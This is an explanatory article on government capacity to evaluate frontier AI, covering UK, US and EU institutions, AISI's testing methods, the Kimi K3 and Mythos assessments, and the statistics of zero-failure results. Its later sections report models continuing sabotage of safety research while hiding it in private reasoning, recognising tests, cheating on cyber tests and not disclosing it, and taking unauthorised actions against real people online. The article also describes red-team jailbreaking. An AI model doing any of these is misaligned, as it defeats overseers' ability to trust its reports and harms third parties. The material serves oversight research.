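# Government capacity to evaluate and regulate advanced AI

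## How governments decide technical questions

Government capacity to evaluate and regulate advanced AI is a state's ability to understand the most capable AI systems, obtain the facts about them, decide what to do and carry out the decision. It became a practical concern in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public body to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2024 the European Union set up an office to supervise general-purpose models. A few companies build these systems. The ministers, presidents and officials who have to answer for the consequences mostly have no training in AI, and they make decisions through procedures that are much older than the field.

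To see how those procedures work, suppose a government wants to require developers to submit every frontier model for testing before release. Someone outside the company would then carry out an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold). In Britain and the United States, companies have so far given outside testers access by agreement. Making this mandatory is partly a technical matter, since somebody has to define which models count and what a sufficient test is. It also affects trade, national security, company secrets and public money, and in every government different people are responsible for these.

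### The United Kingdom

In the UK, civil servants, the permanent officials who are hired on merit and stay when the government changes, give ministers formal advice in a document called a "submission". According to *Making decisions in government* (2023), a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a think tank, a submission typically explains why the minister has to decide, offers several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends a course of action. The supporting evidence is usually in an annex. A minister deciding whether to require testing of AI models would therefore read a few pages of options, with the test results that raised concerns about the models at the back.

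How much of the evidence reaches a minister depends on who summarises it. David Davis, who ran the Brexit department from 2016 to 2018, complained that ten-page papers arrived under a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a private secretary's handwritten note. He called the result "information control, departmental control, debate control". The Institute for Government nonetheless advises ministers to accept that they cannot master every detail, and to rely on officials for expertise while supplying the judgement themselves. Ministers who distrust a briefing can seek advice from outside the department. Iain Duncan Smith, as work and pensions secretary, asked a "red team" of outsiders to review Universal Credit, a large reform of welfare payments. Decisions made within a single department can be very quick. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister until 2018, remembered morning conversations that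 had become decisions by the evening.

A testing duty would involve more than one department. Until July 2026, most of the relevant responsibilities belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Andy Burnham abolished it in his first week as prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing and research body, moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Online safety and telecoms moved to the culture department. The business department took on frontier and emerging technologies, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). Ministers defended the change by arguing that technology underlies every industry and public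 service and should not be isolated in one department. Ball thought Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objected to breaking up a department just after the hard work of establishing it.

A minister with a proposal needs the consent of several other ministers, whoever is right about the design. That consent can come from Cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers under the prime minister, or from a Cabinet committee, a smaller group whose decisions bind the whole government. Many committees settle issues without meeting, through a "write-round" in which the minister sends the proposal to every member and those who disagree write back to the chair. *Navigating Whitehall & Collective Agreement* teaches officials that the minister's letter must include the Treasury's views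 if the proposal involves significant, novel or contentious spending. If the replies conflict, the minister has to resolve the disputed points and write round again.

Few people in government like the write-round. Officials told PoliticsHome, for *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*, that departments have often settled their differences before the letter goes out, so the procedure adds several weeks for nothing. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called it the "bane of every minister's life", but thought ministers would be blindsided on their own subjects without it. This risk is particularly relevant to AI, because a testing duty drafted by biological weapons specialists could easily conflict with a trade agreement or a police contract. Other departments would have a chance to notice the conflict during the write-round.

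One weakness of cabinet committees is that prime ministers create and abolish them at will. Former ministers also told the Institute for Government, for its explainer *Cabinet committees*, that the real decisions had usually been made elsewhere beforehand. In the *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* of May 2026, the committee on digital and technology matters had four members: the prime minister, the chancellor, the prime minister's chief secretary and the technology secretary. Two months later, the post of technology secretary no longer existed.

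A minister can publish a view in an article, but it becomes government policy only when Cabinet colleagues agree to it, which the minister asks them to do by formal letter. The difference came up in September 2026 in an exchange between the chair of the Commons business committee and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the government's approach to AI regulation. Replying to a letter from the chair, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, but had published an article in *The Times*. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

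Even when ministers all agree, they need an act of Parliament to oblige a company to do anything. The bill first needs a place in the legislative programme, which another Cabinet committee prepares. Government lawyers draft it, and both Houses debate and amend it. Technical detail, such as the threshold above which a model counts as frontier, often goes into secondary legislation, which ministers make later under powers in the act and which Parliament can reject but seldom amend. A minister can set up a testing body more quickly, without a new law, once the Treasury has agreed a budget and the Commons has voted the money. AISI was set up this way, and such a body can test only what developers choose to hand over.

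Announcements come well before this process is complete. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). To bind a developer, such a principle would still have to go through the submission, the agreement and the bill. Kenneth Clarke, who held several of the great offices of state, warned that after making a decision, a minister had to check within a month whether anybody had acted on it.

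### The United States

An American president fills roughly 4,000 posts across the federal government, more than a thousand of them with the Senate's approval. These political appointees run the departments and much of the layer below, and they usually leave with the president who chose them. An appointee may well weigh the evidence on whether to require testing of AI systems, a job that a permanent official would do in the British government.

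The proposal would probably begin in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre. This reference calls the centre CAISI throughout, although its name has changed twice. The proposal would then go to the White House, where the offices for science, national security, cyber policy and the budget collect the views of other agencies. The United States has no close equivalent of the British write-round. When agencies disagree, White House staff try to broker an agreement, and if they fail the president decides. Coordinating an agency can come close to running it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that, about six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI.

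The quickest instrument is the executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote. It can only direct agencies to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given, and the next president can revoke it. In October 2023, in the first American attempt at something like a testing duty, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He had to base the requirement on a defence-production statute from 1950. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

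Rules last longer. Where Congress has given an agency authority over a subject, the agency can write rules with the force of law, under a procedure that dates from 1946. It publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and takes comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days. It must then consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule with an explanation. The White House budget office reviews important rules before they are proposed and again before they are final. Companies can challenge a rule in court, where judges may strike it down if the agency exceeded its authority or reasoned arbitrarily. The process commonly takes a year or more. For technical questions, one advantage over the British submission is that outside experts see the draft and the agency has to reply to them in writing.

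An agency can invite public comment without planning to make a rule. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft document from CAISI, which is part of NIST. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from a model. Developers are not legally required to follow best practices of this kind. CAISI has no power to make rules, so a legally binding testing requirement in the United States would have to come from an agency that already has suitable authority or from a new act of Congress.

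Congress also provides the money, through annual appropriations for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. When the House and Senate cannot agree in time, they tend to extend the old amounts, which is a problem for an agency whose work has doubled since the last budget. A president can create a testing centre by signing an order, but its size then depends on congressional committees that may have had no part in the idea. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

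### The European Union

The EU legislates first and builds the capacity afterwards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament then amend and adopt it. A law in the form of a "regulation" applies directly in all 27 countries. The Commission proposed the AI Act, which is a regulation, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

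The Act also divides enforcement. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, which include frontier models. National authorities supervise most of the products that businesses build with AI, from recruitment software to medical devices, and a board with a representative from each member state is meant to keep them consistent. For example, a developer in San Francisco deals with the Commission over its model, while a German hospital that uses a product built on that model deals with a German authority. The Commission may carry out its own evaluations of a general-purpose model, but the Act does not require developers to submit every frontier model for testing before release. The Council and Parliament would have to agree to add that requirement.

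### Generalists and specialists

British civil servants have argued for more than half a century about what the official who writes the submission ought to know. The argument goes back to 1854, when two senior officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, reported on a service staffed largely through patronage. They wrote that government posts attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable" (quoted in Willis's 2019 history of the civil service exams), and recommended recruiting on merit by open competition. A commission to oversee this followed within a year, but competitive examination did not become the main route into the service until about 15 years later (Civil Service, *Timeless values in an age of change*, 2015).

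Northcote and Trevelyan are known, a little unfairly, for inventing the all-rounder. A parallel report on the Indian service, by the historian Thomas Macaulay's committee, praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing related to their future careers. But Northcote and Trevelyan saw advantages in newer and more relevant subjects such as geography and political economy. The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), the report of a two-year official inquiry, traced how people lost sight of this difference as the two services grew. The figure who emerged was the generalist, a clever person who could take a sensible view of any problem and moved often from one to the next.

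The Fulton Committee thought the "cult" of the generalist obsolete at every level of the civil service. Key officials rarely stayed in one job for more than two or three years. Scientists and engineers worked in a separate hierarchy, while a parallel group of generalists controlled policy and money. As a result, the committee wrote in the chapter *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service*, administrators often had to advise on subjects they did not sufficiently understand, or take decisions whose significance they did not fully grasp. In 1963 the entire service employed 19 economists. One of the inquiry's investigators later recalled in the New Statesman that the maxim for specialists was "the expert on tap, but not on top".

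The committee credited generalists with real skill in working the machinery of government and in serving ministers and Parliament. It wanted them to specialise in either economic or social subjects and work beside the scientists on better terms. It did not want to hand government over to the experts, though later retellings sometimes give that impression. Lord Simey, one of its twelve members, entered a reservation on the chapter containing the harshest charges. There is a fair case for generalists in AI too, because an engineer who can measure what a model does may not know how to get a bill through the Lords or why the Treasury will refuse to pay for something.

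Still, the complaint has persisted through several generations of reform. In 2016 the Cabinet Office minister Matt Hancock announced, "Gone are the days of the gifted amateur" (Donaldson 2016, *Specialists welcome*). Ministers and officials have meanwhile grown more impatient with each other. The Institute for Government (2026) reported that ministers find the civil service complacent, while civil servants say that ministers give no clear direction and then blame them for failures.

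The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a deliberate exception to the generalist tradition. It describes its design as "like a startup in the government", and researchers from AI companies and universities lead its research. One of them, Jade Leung, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, and then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

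The United States never developed an administrative class of the British kind. It relies on specialist agencies, whose career staff may spend decades on one subject, and on appointees from companies, law firms and universities. Appointees who learn a subject in office usually take that knowledge with them when they leave after the next election. One specialist agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards, according to ABC News. It has the expertise, the facts and the legal power to regulate car safety, but no American agency has all three for frontier models.

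### The five parts of capacity

The argument over generalists concerns only one part of government capacity. There are at least five, and it helps to consider them separately.

Expertise means having people who can design an evaluation and tell a sound result from a misleading one. Access to information means those people can reach the models and company records they need, early enough and in enough depth. Influence on decisions means their findings change what a minister or president does. Independence means they are free to report findings unwelcome to the company or the government. Speed means the government can learn, decide and act while the decision still matters.

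An invented case shows why a high average is not enough. A country has eighty excellent AI researchers in a public institute. The law gives them access to every frontier model thirty days before release. Their director has a fixed term and can publish without the minister's permission. The prime minister reads the institute's reports and has twice acted on them. On day 12, the testers find that a new model can guide an unskilled user through an attack on hospital networks. On day 14, the director tells the minister, who immediately agrees that the release must wait. But an order to delay it needs written consent from four other departments. The Treasury asks for an estimate of the cost, and the trade ministry wants to consult the country where the developer has its headquarters. The company releases the model on day 30 without breaking any rule, and the last department replies on day 41.

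This government had few weaknesses in its staff, legal access, reporting rules or record of listening, and it failed only because it acted too slowly. If it had been able to issue its order in an afternoon but had no right to see the model, its testers would have learned of the problem only from the hospitals.

The parts can also conflict. A testing body close to the head of government may get the government's attention more easily but find it harder to publish bad news. Americans debated this in November 2026, after CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics worried that politics or the industry might now influence the centre's findings, while others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office raises the same issue in a milder form.

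### The AI bodies and the four views

The British and American public bodies have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. The British institute opened in November 2023 with "Safety" in its name. The government later replaced the word with "Security" to reflect a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, as UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The American centre has also dropped "Safety" from its name.

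| Body | Names | Parent | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (since February 2025) | DSIT until July 2026; Cabinet Office since then | Ministerial decision; no founding act of Parliament |
| US: CAISI | US AI Safety Institute (2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (by October 2026) | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Decision of the commerce secretary; no founding act of Congress |
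| EU: AI Office | Unchanged since 2024 | European Commission (the directorate-general for digital policy) | Commission decision of January 2024; the Commission's supervisory powers come from the AI Act |

The largest difference, shown in the last column, is whether a body has a statutory footing, meaning that legislation fixes its existence, duties and powers. The Commission's supervision of general-purpose models has this footing. Ministers and presidents created the British and American bodies without legislation, and could abolish or move them in the same way.

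People who agree that governments need more capacity disagree about who should do the technical work. Some favour a civilian institute inside government, which they say can recruit specialists, earn developers' cooperation and advise leaders directly. Others favour the security agencies, arguing that the gravest risks involve weapons and cyberattacks, and that only people with security clearances can use classified knowledge of both to judge a model. A third group favours regulators with legal powers, arguing that knowledge achieves little unless the body that holds it can demand information, set conditions and punish refusal. A fourth would leave the checking to developers and independent verifiers, arguing that the state will never match the companies' pay or pace.

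## The case for expert testing bodies inside government

The politicians who created AISI argued that a state unable to test AI models itself has to rely on developers' claims about what those models can do. A week before the institute opened, Rishi Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models fastest. He concluded that governments "should not rely on them marking their own homework".

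Sunak also said that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, explained that testing for these risks requires very sensitive knowledge. A company's testers can ask a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, but the people best able to judge the danger of its answer may work for the state under secrecy rules. The paper added that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

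Sunak therefore concluded that Britain should learn to test AI before writing laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The same day, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the premise "overly bleak" and pointed to extensive research on how AI works and its social and ethical risks. That is a good answer for familiar harms, such as biased decisions, but a weaker one for the newest models. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even the developers. A government can also test and legislate at the same time, so the argument for an institute holds even if Sunak was wrong to delay the law.

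### From taskforce to institute

The New York Times traced the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. His government gave the work to a taskforce, announced that April with £100 million in funding. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. The new body was to have the same agility and delegated authority, so that its leaders could make decisions that would normally go up through the department. Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

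When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. Hogarth described this in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), which also quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saying that nobody in government could get the technology right. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had 50 years of combined frontier experience. Hogarth (2023) reported that the total had reached 150 by the end of October. Combined years of experience are a crude measure of what a government understands, but it is hard to imagine an ordinary civil service recruitment round raising the total from three to 150 in under five months.

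AISI's start-up design began with the taskforce, which hired quickly and brought in outside organisations for skills it lacked, including a cybersecurity firm and a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was still accountable for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and new recruits had to follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and already knew the civil service well, while Hogarth admitted he was still learning how to "speak 'civil service'".

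This arrangement was a practical answer to the long-running dispute between generalists and specialists. Researchers ran the research, and experienced officials got them money and computers and made sure they were heard in government. A university laboratory could have hired the same scientists, but it would have been outside government. Judging by staffing in June 2023, an ordinary policy team would have had only one scientist.

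On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described as a permanent body. The founding paper gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, by testing models, doing research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials, so the testers no longer had to promote the technology as well, although their department still did.

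The UK government also wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any system "safe". AISI said a year later that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. Several governments, including those of Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia, have since set up similar institutes. The British one now has £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute, and more than 100 technical staff.

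### How a government tests a model

If a developer lends AISI a new model a few weeks before release, the testers begin by choosing a risk and turning it into a question they can answer. They can check whether the model can help someone with no scientific training write workable laboratory instructions, but "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. The founding paper set four priorities: deliberate misuse, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. The choice of risk limits what the results can show, because a model's score on hacking tasks doesn't show how well it can persuade voters.

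Next they build the tasks. The cheapest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, in biology and chemistry. A model that can answer questions may still be unable to do the work, so the testers also set longer tasks, such as writing the full instructions for an experiment. Other AI models mark these out of ten, and a mark below five means an essential component is missing. AISI then had some of the instructions tried in a laboratory to check that the marks were meaningful.

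In cybersecurity, the short tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The longer ones take place in a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out every step of an attack. AISI explained that the short tasks test particular skills, while the ranges test whether a model can sustain a plan over a long attack.

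The most direct way to test a model is to see what people can do with it. In one study, AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus, a standard procedure in virology. Some used frontier models and some had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for the people with AI (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. If a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

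Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, or they will underestimate what it can do. A model can do much more with software tools, good instructions and time to work than it can in a plain chat window. Engineers call the tools and instructions a scaffold. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the text processing the original needed.

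The amount of computing power a model can use matters for the same reason. Testers normally cap it for each attempt, and in 2026 AISI found that raising the caps changed both the measured ability and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. For some tests, developers also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. AISI still thinks it may be underestimating models' maximum abilities, partly because it often cannot retrain them for a task as a determined attacker might.

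With the safeguards back on, a separate AISI group called the red team tries to get past them. The team let reporters from The New York Times watch it work on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. It used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually complied. AISI measures a safeguard by how long an expert needs to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. That time rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

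Raw scores mean little without a comparison to human performance. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. By late 2025 the best models were beating the biology experts by up to 60%. That works out to a score of about 61%, which would seem mediocre without the experts' result for comparison. For cyber tasks, the comparison is usually with the time a professional would need. This is weaker evidence because AISI relies on experts' estimates rather than timing people on every task.

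Finally, the testers report the weaknesses directly to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Officials and the security agencies receive findings that AISI does not publish, and the public gets a version without the details that would help an attacker. If the findings are alarming, AISI can warn the developer and the minister but cannot delay the release.

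### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of AISI's work on more than 30 models. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suitable for an apprentice, and two years later they succeeded at about half. The success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, it rose from 5% to 60%. The models did worst at the later steps, however, and AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

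In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring went well beyond the new trend, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the first estimate implies nearly a threefold increase and the revised one nearly sixfold. A department that had planned its cyber defences around the December figure would have expected models to improve much more slowly than they did.

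One of the two models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of its ten attempts.

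The simulated company had no security staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not tell whether well-defended networks were at risk. A minister could use this finding to urge small organisations to install security updates, as AISI did, but not to warn the country that attacks are about to bring down the banks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the same simulation, and a newer version of Mythos later completed every attack simulation AISI had.

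Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody tells it to misbehave. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, also from April 2026, tested four Anthropic models, two of them not yet released, in 297 scenarios where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. Each had chances to sabotage safety research, such as work on making future models easier to control, and none did. In a harder test, AISI gave the models a work record in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning mentioned the sabotage while its visible work looked innocent. The figure for two older models was 5 to 8%, and AISI does not know why Mythos Preview's was so much higher.

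### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. In July 2026 they turned to Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall it, and anyone can download it, run it and cheaply strip out its safeguards.

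UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The test awards credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to taking full control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control on any of the flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 of them on average.

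They also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, so its results can be compared with those from April. Each model had ten attempts with the same compute limit.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (AISI, April) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (AISI, April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (AISI and CAISI, July) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models (AISI and CAISI, July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

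The institutes' main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the frontier. A minister might still worry more about the one attack it completed. No model had completed one before April, and by July a model that anyone would soon be able to download had done so. The comparison also overstates the threat from the American models, because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the assessment describes a less capable model whose users can access more of its capability.

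The institutes acknowledged gaps in the evidence. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

### Fifty trials without a failure

We can calculate how much a result of zero proves from the number of trials. This applies to Kimi K3's zero out of 41 and to the absence of sabotage in 297 scenarios, although both look decisive.

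Suppose AISI gives a model 50 chances to do something forbidden and it never does. Let *p* be the true probability that it fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of 50 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. For a model that fails 2% of the time this comes to 36%, so testers would see a perfect record more than a third of the time. To find the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence, set the probability of a clean record to 5% and solve:

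(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that passes 50 trials without a failure could still be failing about 6% of the time (3/50). That figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

A failure rate of 6% would mean 60,000 failures in a million uses. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but 50 trials cannot establish that. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. Running that many trials is impractical when each is a simulated attack that lasts for hours.

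By the same rule, finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%, and Kimi K3's zero out of 41 is consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. Kimi K3's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. If the testers catch only half of the failures, the limit after 50 clean trials rises from 6% to about 12%. If the test differs from real use in a way that matters, running more trials will not correct for the difference.

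Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because one complete attack is enough to show that Kimi K3 can carry one out under those conditions. Its success rate is much less certain. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and Mythos Preview's three in ten with a rate from about 7% to 65%. These counts alone can't show which model is better at the task, so that comparison has to rely on the average number of steps and the other tests.

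A minister can therefore conclude from a clean result that failures are not very common in situations like the ones tested. If failures would be minor and easy to reverse, that may be enough to let a release go ahead. If one failure could help somebody make a weapon, an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate offers almost no reassurance, and the minister should ask what else would prevent the harm.

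### The main objections

Critics of government testing often say that it measures what a model can do rather than whether it is safe. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what other tools they have and how well the rest of society defends itself. High scores may even make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI reported that sceptics had observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

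AISI largely accepts the point. In its founding paper, it said there might be "fundamental limitations" in how well evaluations can assess risk, and described testing as an early warning system. That is a more modest aim than certification and easier to defend, because a warning can be useful even if it doesn't measure the full risk. The objection is stronger against using AISI's tests to license releases, which would require someone to decide how much capability is too much and which safeguards would make up for it.

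A more awkward problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of sabotage tests for places where a model raised the possibility that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The study also showed models pairs of records, one from a test and one from real work, and asked which was the test.

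To fix this, they made the tests more realistic. They copied the tools and working habits of a real coding assistant, then gave models ordinary tasks in both the imitation and the real setting. Even the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, the models could still spot the test in the sabotage scenarios, because an invitation to tamper with safety research is suspicious even in a realistic setting.

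Souly and colleagues answered this too, arguing that a model's behaviour in a test is still a fair guide if the model would be just as suspicious of such a task in real work. That holds only while models meet those tasks in both settings and react the same way. By April 2026, AISI had found that all four models in its newer sabotage study could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. It said it could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised the test. Nobody has yet shown that this was the reason, and in more than 2,700 records of earlier tests AISI found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming. But its detector could catch only models that wrote down their intentions.

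Models can also spoil a test by cheating, which makes them look more capable than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked afterwards. AISI's staff read through the records by hand before publishing a result, and believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published figures. Testers working to a developer's release date may not have time for this.

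A week after that study appeared, AISI discovered that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber exercises, models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of resulting harm, but the institute admitted mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. In September it tested for similar behaviour in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

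The incident is evidence both for and against testing inside government. Switching off a model's filters to learn what it can do is hazardous, and a public body that does so needs the same precautions as a hazardous laboratory. But the people who caused the behaviour also told the government and the public about it in detail within weeks. A developer could have chosen not to disclose it.

The last worry is that a good result will persuade people to stop looking for problems. AISI guards against this by refusing to call anything safe and by publishing the limitations of its findings alongside them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also left out the names of the models, which makes it hard for a company to use the results as an endorsement. In practice, AISI's results have offered little reassurance about safeguards, because it has broken all the ones it tested.

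The danger is greater inside government, where findings pass through layers of summary before they reach ministers. "We found no sabotage" is short and memorable, but the qualification that the models could tell they were in a test takes longer to explain and is easily lost. Officials could reduce the risk by never reporting a zero on its own. They could instead write "No failures in 50 trials, so up to 6% is possible, and the model may have recognised the test", which fits on one line of a submission. They would also need to date the result, because developers can update a model after release, and the version people are using in June may not be the one that passed in March.

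## The case for classified testing by security agencies

AISI withholds its most dangerous findings from the public but shares them with the security agencies. The United States went further in June 2026, when President Trump gave a security agency the central role. He directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks, to decide which AI models the government should ask to examine early.

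The case for classified testing starts with harms that could be both severe and close at hand. An attack on a power grid, or a pathogen released on purpose, may kill people before anyone can respond, whereas people can notice when a model treats job applicants unfairly, complain and put it right. Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to *UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

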